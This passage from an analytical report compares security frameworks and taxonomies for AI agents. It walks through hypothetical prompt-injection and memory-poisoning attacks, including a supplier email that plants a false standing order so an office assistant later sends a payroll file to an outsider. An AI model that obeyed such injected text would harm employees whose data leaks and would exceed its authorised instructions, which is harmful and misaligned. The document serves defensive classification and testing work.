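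In the paper's main example, an attacker edits the "Laptop Setup" page of a company wiki, adding hidden instructions for an HR chatbot to email out the payroll file whenever someone asks about payroll. An employee later asks how to see her payslip on her laptop, and the chatbot sends the file. This resembles the supplier's email, but if the attacker had no right to edit the wiki, he broke integrity under the statutory definition before the chatbot read anything. In that case, ordinary access control on the wiki could have stopped him, whereas the company has no such control over what a supplier writes in his own email.

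*Securing Agentic AI* also surveys other frameworks and finds them fragmented, with few giving security teams step-by-step instructions. It is too pessimistic in claiming that no formal guarantees exist against attacks such as prompt injection. The model itself has no such guarantees, but systems such as FIDES guarantee that certain tool calls cannot happen whatever the model does.

### NIST's control overlays

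NIST is preparing overlays, which are closer to instructions. Each overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular use from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of hundreds of security controls for government systems. Examples of these controls are AC-06, least privilege, and SC-07(10), which prevents data from leaving a system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* states that the overlays protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The five planned use cases include one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

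The title is new. On 20 October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order of 29 September, which requires federal agencies to use that term. Progress on the content has been slower:

- In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper. NIST then aimed to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October.
- In January 2026, it issued an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, with drafts of that overlay and a general introduction due by June.
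- In October 2026, the project page still listed the January outline as its latest draft.

The agent overlay is the last in the planned series, which NIST (2026) expects to finish in 2027 if resources allow, so federal agencies don't have a draft of it yet.

The outline matches each attack in NIST's own taxonomy, AI 100-2, with controls that counter it. It notes which of those controls an organisation should already have, assuming a system whose failure would do moderate damage, and then adapts the controls to the use case. For example, it adapts least privilege by giving models and data pipelines, as well as people, only the access they need.

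Starting from AI 100-2 could leave a gap when the series reaches agents, because that taxonomy has no entry for an agent's memory. An overlay that followed it closely would have no attack to match with a control for poisoned memories. NIST can still fill the gap, since it has invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

### Which properties appear

In this comparison, "named" means the property appears by name in a framework's aims, definitions or categories. "Implied" means the framework covers the loss of that property in other words. Cisco's row covers only the two objectives that changed in 2026.

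| Framework | Unit classified | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Threats | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Microsoft | Failure modes | Named | Named | Named | Implied |
| OWASP Top 10 | Risks | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques | Implied | Named | Named | Implied |
| Cisco | Objectives and techniques | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent |
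| Coalition for Secure AI | Design principles | Named | Named | Implied | Implied |
| *Securing Agentic AI* | Threats, by what is new about agents | Named | Named | Named | Implied |
| NIST overlays | Controls | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Nichols and colleagues | Research goals | Named | Named | Named | Named |

A framework can name a security property without explaining it. Nichols and colleagues list eight goals in one sentence, adding privacy, trustworthiness, nonrepudiation and auditability to the four in the table, and define none of them. OWASP doesn't name any of the four in its headings, but it describes their loss in more detail than Nichols and colleagues do.

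### What each kind of list is good for

With a list of risks, a team knows where to look. Microsoft suggests asking of each failure mode whether it can occur in a given system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. A tester can check in an afternoon whether hidden text on a screen can redirect the agent, but "preserve integrity" is too broad to test directly. Teams can also score specific risks and match them to controls. OWASP has a system for scoring agent risks, with guidance on using the scores to decide whether a product may be released. Its library includes a guide that links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in other frameworks. Nobody could score integrity in general this way, because the severity of losing it depends on what an attacker does with the agent.

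Such a list includes only the threats its writers thought of. Microsoft's first version had no category for visual attacks, so a company that planned its tests from that version in 2025 might never have tested its assistant on a web page with hidden text. The company could also have specified a property, for example that salary data may go only to listed recipients, and had software check every outgoing message against it. That check would have stopped the assistant from sending the payroll file to an outsider, whether the instruction arrived by email, in a plugin or as invisible text on a screen.

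With a stated property, a team can also tell when it has finished. An agent that passes tests for all ten OWASP risks has been shown to resist only the attacks the testers tried. Costa and colleagues could prove a result about every possible email only because they had first stated a condition for FIDES to meet. After an incident, knowing which property was violated answers questions that the risk category leaves open. The company whose salaries leaked has to tell its staff about the leak, regardless of whether the security team classifies the attack as goal hijacking or tool misuse.

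But a written property can give false confidence if nobody asks how it might fail. The rule about salary data would not prevent a leak if the software checked only attachments and the assistant could put salaries in a web address, as in EchoLeak. A tester working from a list of known attacks would probably try that. So it makes sense to first write a property for each thing worth protecting, then go through the risk lists looking for ways to break those properties.

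## One attack classified under several taxonomies

A company that starts from security properties has to choose which ones to use. The published sets differ enough that two analysts could classify the same incident under different names. Baek and colleagues published one of the broadest sets for agents in September 2026. Their taxonomy links features of an attack that most other taxonomies record separately.

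### Eight properties and four dimensions

Baek and colleagues keep confidentiality and availability from the classical three. They split integrity into four properties, then add oversight and physical safety.

| Property | What must hold | How the office assistant could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Information reaches only those authorised to have it | It sends salaries to a supplier |
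| Availability | Authorised users can use the agent when they need it | A tool draws it into an endless loop |
| Goal integrity | No adversary redirects it from its authorised objective | An email turns a request for a summary into a search for passwords |
| State and knowledge integrity | Nobody changes its observations, memory or shared records without authority | A false note enters its memory |
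| Action and authorization integrity | Its actions stay within delegated authority, even when it combines several tools | It approves an invoice that the employee has no right to approve |
| Interaction and trust integrity | It interprets text according to who wrote it and what authority they have | It treats a supplier's sentence as the employee's order |
| Oversight and accountability | Supervisors can see, trace and stop its important actions | It asks for approval so often that she stops reading |
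| Physical safety | Its physical actions don't cause injury or damage | It can't, unless someone connects it to a machine |

For most properties on the list, whether an action is a violation depends on whether it was authorized, but physical safety is an exception. A robot arm that crushes someone's hand violates physical safety even if the operator was entitled to order the movement.

Baek and colleagues describe each threat with four sets of labels, which they write as

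*T* = ⟨*S*, *B*, *P*, *A*⟩.

Here *S* is the affected surface (such as memory or tools), *B* the boundary crossed, *P* the property violated and *A* the architecture in which researchers have tested the threat. The architecture may be a single agent, or several agents arranged as a hierarchy, pipeline, group of peers or changing network.

*S*, *B* and *P* describe the threat itself, whereas *A* describes the evidence about it. A threat that nobody has tested has an empty *A*, however dangerous it is. Baek and colleagues warn that a threat may still occur in an architecture that its entry doesn't list.

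They group threats into 32 families and label each with the property it violates and the boundary it crosses. Two experiments they discuss show why it helps to record both. In AiTM, an attacker intercepts messages between agents and makes them change their answers to a multiple-choice test. In MAMA, one agent tries to extract invented personal details that only another agent holds. Both attacks cross the boundary between agents, but AiTM violates goal integrity as well as interaction and trust integrity, while MAMA violates confidentiality.

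Agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable to AiTM's attack, yet chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked least in MAMA. Baek and colleagues see no contradiction, because the experiments gave the attacker different powers and measured different properties. But a company couldn't tell whether a chain would make its own system safer if it knew only that both attacks exploit communication between agents.

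### Six classifications of a payroll leak

Suppose a supplier who has no payroll contract attacks the office assistant through its memory:

1. **Reading.** The employee asks for a summary of the supplier mail. One email falsely states that the finance department copies the payroll file to an outside archive whenever it reports the payroll total, and asks the assistant to remember this.
2. **Saving.** The assistant saves the note "Copy the payroll file to the archive when reporting the total", without recording where the rule came from.
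3. **Recall.** A week later, in a new session, she asks the assistant to email the payroll total to the finance director. The software retrieves the note, and the model treats it as her standing order.
4. **Sending.** The assistant sends the director the total and sends the whole file to the supplier's "archive".

None of the six publications compared here classifies exactly this attack, but their definitions and nearest examples suggest these labels:

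| Framework | Reading | Saving | Recall | Sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (Vassilev and colleagues) | Indirect prompt injection | Integrity, but no entry for memory | Integrity, but no entry for memory | Privacy and integrity |
| Siu and colleagues, March | None | Action alignment and source authorization, if saving is an action | None until the assistant acts | Action alignment, source authorization and data isolation |
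| Siu and colleagues, July | None | Data isolation, plus source authorization if the assistant obeyed the email | Source authorization | Data isolation, plus task or action alignment |
| Qu and colleagues | None | Instruction integrity | Possibly judgment integrity | Instruction integrity and data flow integrity |
| Kim and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection, through an untrusted interface | Integrity (data corruption) | Integrity (wrong instruction followed) and contextual security | Confidentiality (data leak) and integrity (unauthorised action) |
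| Baek and colleagues | Agent–tool boundary crossed | State and knowledge integrity | Goal integrity, and interaction and trust integrity | Confidentiality, and action and authorization integrity |

All six frameworks treat the last step as a violation, and most of the disagreement concerns what happens before it.

Reading the email violates none of the properties defined by Siu and colleagues or Qu and colleagues, because the employee asked the assistant to read it. The other three frameworks can record this step because they also list the ways an attacker gets in. However, the NIST index gives indirect prompt injection the same code, NISTAML.015, under availability, integrity and privacy, so someone reading an incident report that contained only that code could not tell that salaries had leaked.

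Looking up "memory poisoning" can also mislead an investigator. Kim and colleagues reserve that name for attacks by an internal adversary who can manipulate the agent's memory directly. The supplier only sent an email, so in their scheme he is an external adversary using indirect prompt injection. An investigator who chose the category by its name might waste days looking for an intruder in the memory store. Baek and colleagues use the same term for a family of attacks that can enter through the agent's tools, which fits the email. The nearest term in the NIST index, "data poisoning", refers to the training data, and retraining the model would not remove the false note.

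### Saving the note

In their July paper, Siu and colleagues classify a poisoned record's first entry into memory as a data isolation violation. Baek and colleagues classify memory poisoning under state and knowledge integrity. Both describe the same fault, that the supplier's text reached a store he had no right to influence.

Siu and colleagues justify their choice by describing memory poisoning as a violation that information-flow control was designed to catch. Such control covers untrusted data as well as secrets. Their March framework also defines *R* as containing permissions to "access or influence" something. A company could therefore write a rule that suppliers may not influence the assistant's memory, and the note would violate that rule.

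However, most of the July paper's examples of data isolation are leaks, such as one customer's account balance appearing in another customer's session. An engineer who built a check from those examples would look for secrets leaving. The supplier's email contains no secret, so it would pass the check and enter the memory. "State integrity" seems the better name for this step because it would lead her to check what may enter the memory. It also matches the classical use of "integrity" for unauthorised changes.

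Baek and colleagues' definition doesn't settle whether "unauthorized modification" includes a note that the assistant had permission to write.

The March paper has no label for the step in which the agent saves the false record. Siu and colleagues describe how the record enters the memory, but they place the violation later, when the agent retrieves the record and acts on it. In their example, a malicious document makes an agent remember that a user called Alice has administrator rights. Source authorization fails when the agent gives her access to a database.

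Their formula can detect the problem earlier, but only if the assistant saves the note with a tool call. That call fails action alignment because a summary doesn't require it, and fails source authorization because the supplier prompted it. If the software instead condenses the session into a note automatically, the assistant takes no action to which the formula could apply, so the problem goes undetected until the following week.

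### Sending the file

Nearly everyone would call the final email a breach of confidentiality. Qu and colleagues call it a failure of data flow *integrity*. They give three examples of this failure:

- Credentials that an agent loaded while debugging end up in an outgoing email.
- One user's private budget appears in a reply to another user.
- An agent takes a file path that it was meant to read from and uses it as a place to write.

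The first two examples are leaks, which classical security would put under confidentiality. Only the misused file path is clearly an integrity problem. The detailed rule with these examples is also mostly about secrecy.

The name follows from the comparison with a compiler, in which any departure from the user's intent, including a leak, is a loss of integrity. This is consistent, but it could confuse people responding to an incident. A manager who reads that the payroll file suffered an "integrity failure" might compare it with a backup, find no changes, and fail to tell the staff that their salaries have leaked.

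User intent also explains only part of the property. If the employee knowingly told the assistant to send the file somewhere that company rules forbid, the assistant would be following her intent, but the data flow rule would still block the transfer because the destination is unauthorised. Enforcing the company's restrictions against a user is a normal use of a confidentiality policy.

Qu and colleagues require software to mark sensitive data and keep the marks across sessions. This would help with the payroll file, because the mail tool could check the file's mark before sending. But a sensitivity mark wouldn't show that the note came from the supplier. The system would also need a record of the note's origin, which the assistant discarded when it saved the note.

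The recall step is harder to place in their scheme because the assistant has decided to trust the note but hasn't yet called a tool. Their instruction integrity property applies to actions, but judgment integrity could cover the decision. They developed judgment integrity for biased reviews and rankings, though, so another analyst might reasonably wait until the email step and record only a violation of instruction integrity.

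The two papers by Siu and colleagues also classify the sending step differently. Under the March definition, action alignment fails because the employee's request didn't call for copying the file. Under the July definition, which is based on the agent's current objective, action alignment fails only if the assistant is still pursuing her request. If the note gave it a new goal, task alignment fails instead. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between the two requires inferring the agent's intent. They call this problem tractable and point to research on recognising plans, but the salaries reach the same address in either case, so a company may prefer a classification that doesn't depend on intent.

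### All the labels or the first failure

Baek and colleagues allow any number of labels and don't record their order. The payroll attack gets five of their eight properties, and an attack with the steps reversed could get the same five. For example, the supplier might first trick the assistant into leaking the payroll, then use the real salary figures to write a false message convincing enough that the assistant saves it to memory. A check on memory would prevent the leak in the original attack but would come too late in the reversed one.

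Siu and colleagues, writing in July, instead ask which property failed first and which later failures it made possible. This is more useful for deciding what to repair, since a check at any point in the sequence could have stopped everything after it. The classification also depends more on details, because different failures could leave the same note in memory. If the assistant saved the note because of an instruction in the supplier's email, source authorization failed first. If the developer had told the assistant to save anything relevant, it didn't need to obey the supplier, and data isolation failed first.

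The answer also depends on how far back the logs go. An investigator with logs of only the second session would conclude that the failures began when the assistant relied on its own memory. She might then add a warning to retrieved notes but do nothing to stop the assistant from saving more false ones.

Under the July definitions, saving the note and sending the file both violate data isolation. If the incident report lists "data isolation" once, a reader can't tell whether the label refers to the planted note, the leaked salaries or both.

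The choice of method also affects statistics. A company that counts every label would include this attack among its confidentiality breaches, but one that counts only the first failure would record a problem with authority or memory, and readers of its annual figures might conclude that its agents rarely leak anything. It seems best to record each step on its own line, with all the labels that apply to it, so that analysts can count the leaks and still see what came before them.

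### What researchers have tested

A taxonomy can include a threat that nobody has tested. Baek and colleagues therefore examined 22 studies more closely to find out which threats researchers have demonstrated. Each study had to include an attack on an agent, enough detail about the experiment to classify it, and published material that others could inspect, such as code, attack prompts or test data.

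Most of these studies concern prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Human oversight, governance and attacks that persist across sessions get less attention. Sixteen studies test single agents and six test groups of agents. Only seven test a defence, and Baek and colleagues point out that this count doesn't show whether the attackers adapted to the defence.

They also reviewed 11 benchmarks, ten of which test only single agents. Ten of the 11 are associated with studies among the 22, so the two reviews draw largely on the same evidence.

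Of the 11, a benchmark called AgentLAB comes closest to the payroll attack. Its 644 attack cases include memory tests that plant malicious records in one phase and exploit them in a later scenario. AgentDojo's 629 security cases test whether text returned by a tool redirects the agent during a task, so an assistant could pass all of them and still save the supplier's note to use the following week.

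Success rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable, because researchers count different things as success. AgentDojo checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's objective in a simulated environment. AiTM checks whether the agents changed their test answers as instructed, and MAMA counts the personal details the attacking agent recovered.

Baek and colleagues therefore propose separating three levels of success. The payroll attack could reach each of them:

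- *Model compromise.* The supplier's sentence changes the assistant's text, for instance by appearing in the summary as company policy.
- *Agent compromise.* It changes the assistant's memory, plan or chosen action. This happens when the assistant saves the note.
- *System impact.* It causes an unauthorised, harmful or lasting change that somebody can verify, such as the payroll file arriving at the outside address.

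Suppose an attack changes the summary in 60 of 100 trials, plants the note in 30 and extracts the file in 10. Three researchers could accurately report success rates of 60%, 30% and 10% for the same assistant, depending on which outcome each counts as success.

Measuring only the final result can also make an incapable agent look secure. The position paper by Siu and colleagues cites the WASP benchmark, where agents seemed safe because they lacked the skill to finish the injected task. If the office assistant accepts the supplier's instruction but attaches the wrong file, it has already violated source authorization. A more capable model might make the same mistake about authority but attach the right file.

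Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their review left out studies that may contain good evidence but released no code or data. The gaps they report therefore describe the studies they selected, not the whole field. For example, their 11 benchmarks don't include Yang and colleagues' MemoryDojo, which tests much the same kind of attack as the payroll leak. Publishing code or data also doesn't mean that anyone else has reproduced the results, and a later researcher may not have the same commercial model, tool versions or starting memory.

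### Forty-five attacks with innocent versions

The classifications above depend on who ordered an action and why, but many tests are built around actions that look harmful. One author of the July position paper therefore looked for innocent versions of all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo (27) and WASP (18), and found one for each.

Some of the tasks look alarming. One adds a login key to a software project and makes it valid for ten years, though the project's owner might want this for a trusted backup server. Another sends someone else an overview of the user's scheduled bank payments, which a mortgage lender might need. Other tasks, such as creating a one-hour calendar event or downvoting a Reddit post, would hardly attract attention.

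Siu and colleagues conclude that the confusion between authorised behaviour and attacks is a "structural property" of judging security by the content of actions. The exercise supports the narrower claim that content alone can't determine whether an action is authorised or an attack.

The evidence has several limits:

- One person wrote all the scenarios while looking for innocent explanations. The paper doesn't report that anyone else rated their plausibility.
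- Some scenarios are more convincing than others. One task invites a man called Fred to a workspace, adds him to a channel and then removes him, and the innocent explanation is a test of a script for hiring and dismissing staff.
- A possible scenario may still be rare. If nearly all requests of a certain kind were attacks, a filter that delayed them could be useful despite an occasional mistake.
- The paper's list replaces many details with phrases such as "a specified email" or "a specified domain". A real filter would see the address, which might provide evidence of an attack.
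- The 45 tasks come from only two benchmarks, so they say little about how often ordinary users make such requests.

A better test would keep the action fixed and change the circumstances, as Siu and colleagues suggest for measuring action alignment. A tester could create two situations in which the office assistant might email the same file to a payroll contractor. In one, the employee orders the transfer. In the other, she asks for a summary, and the contractor's message contains the order. The assistant has distinguished the two situations only if it sends the file in the first and refuses in the second. Sending it both times is insecure, while an assistant that always refuses is useless for payroll.

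### Whether analysts would choose the same labels

A taxonomy is much less useful for comparing incidents if trained people apply it differently. Baek and colleagues describe how they coded their studies, but they don't report how often two coders gave the same study the same labels.

Their own tables suggest that agreement may be difficult. Both tables classify AgentDojo's injected instructions under goal integrity, but the table of threat families adds "interaction and trust integrity", while a later table of selected experiments adds "action and authorization integrity" instead.

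This needn't be a mistake, since Baek and colleagues explain that a family's labels summarise many attacks and may not all apply to each one, whereas the later table describes a particular experiment. But all three labels seem to fit AgentDojo, since the agent adopts the attacker's goal, misjudges the authority of a tool's output and takes an unauthorised action. Two analysts who followed different tables could therefore disagree and both have defensible answers. Cisco merged prompt injection and jailbreaking partly in response to the same problem.

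A proper study would give several analysts the same incident reports, have them choose labels independently, and compare the results. It would also have to allow for agreement by luck. Researchers often do this for two analysts with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which the analysts agree and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose two analysts each find a violation of goal integrity in 80 of 100 incidents, and they agree on 80 of the 100. That sounds good, but chance alone would produce agreement on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Kappa is then only about 0.38, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no better than chance.

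The study should report each property separately, because analysts would probably agree much more on some than on others. They can check whether the payroll file reached an outside address and whether the recipient was on the list of people allowed to have it. To decide whether goal integrity failed, they first have to agree on the assistant's goal, which the employee may have described in only one short sentence.
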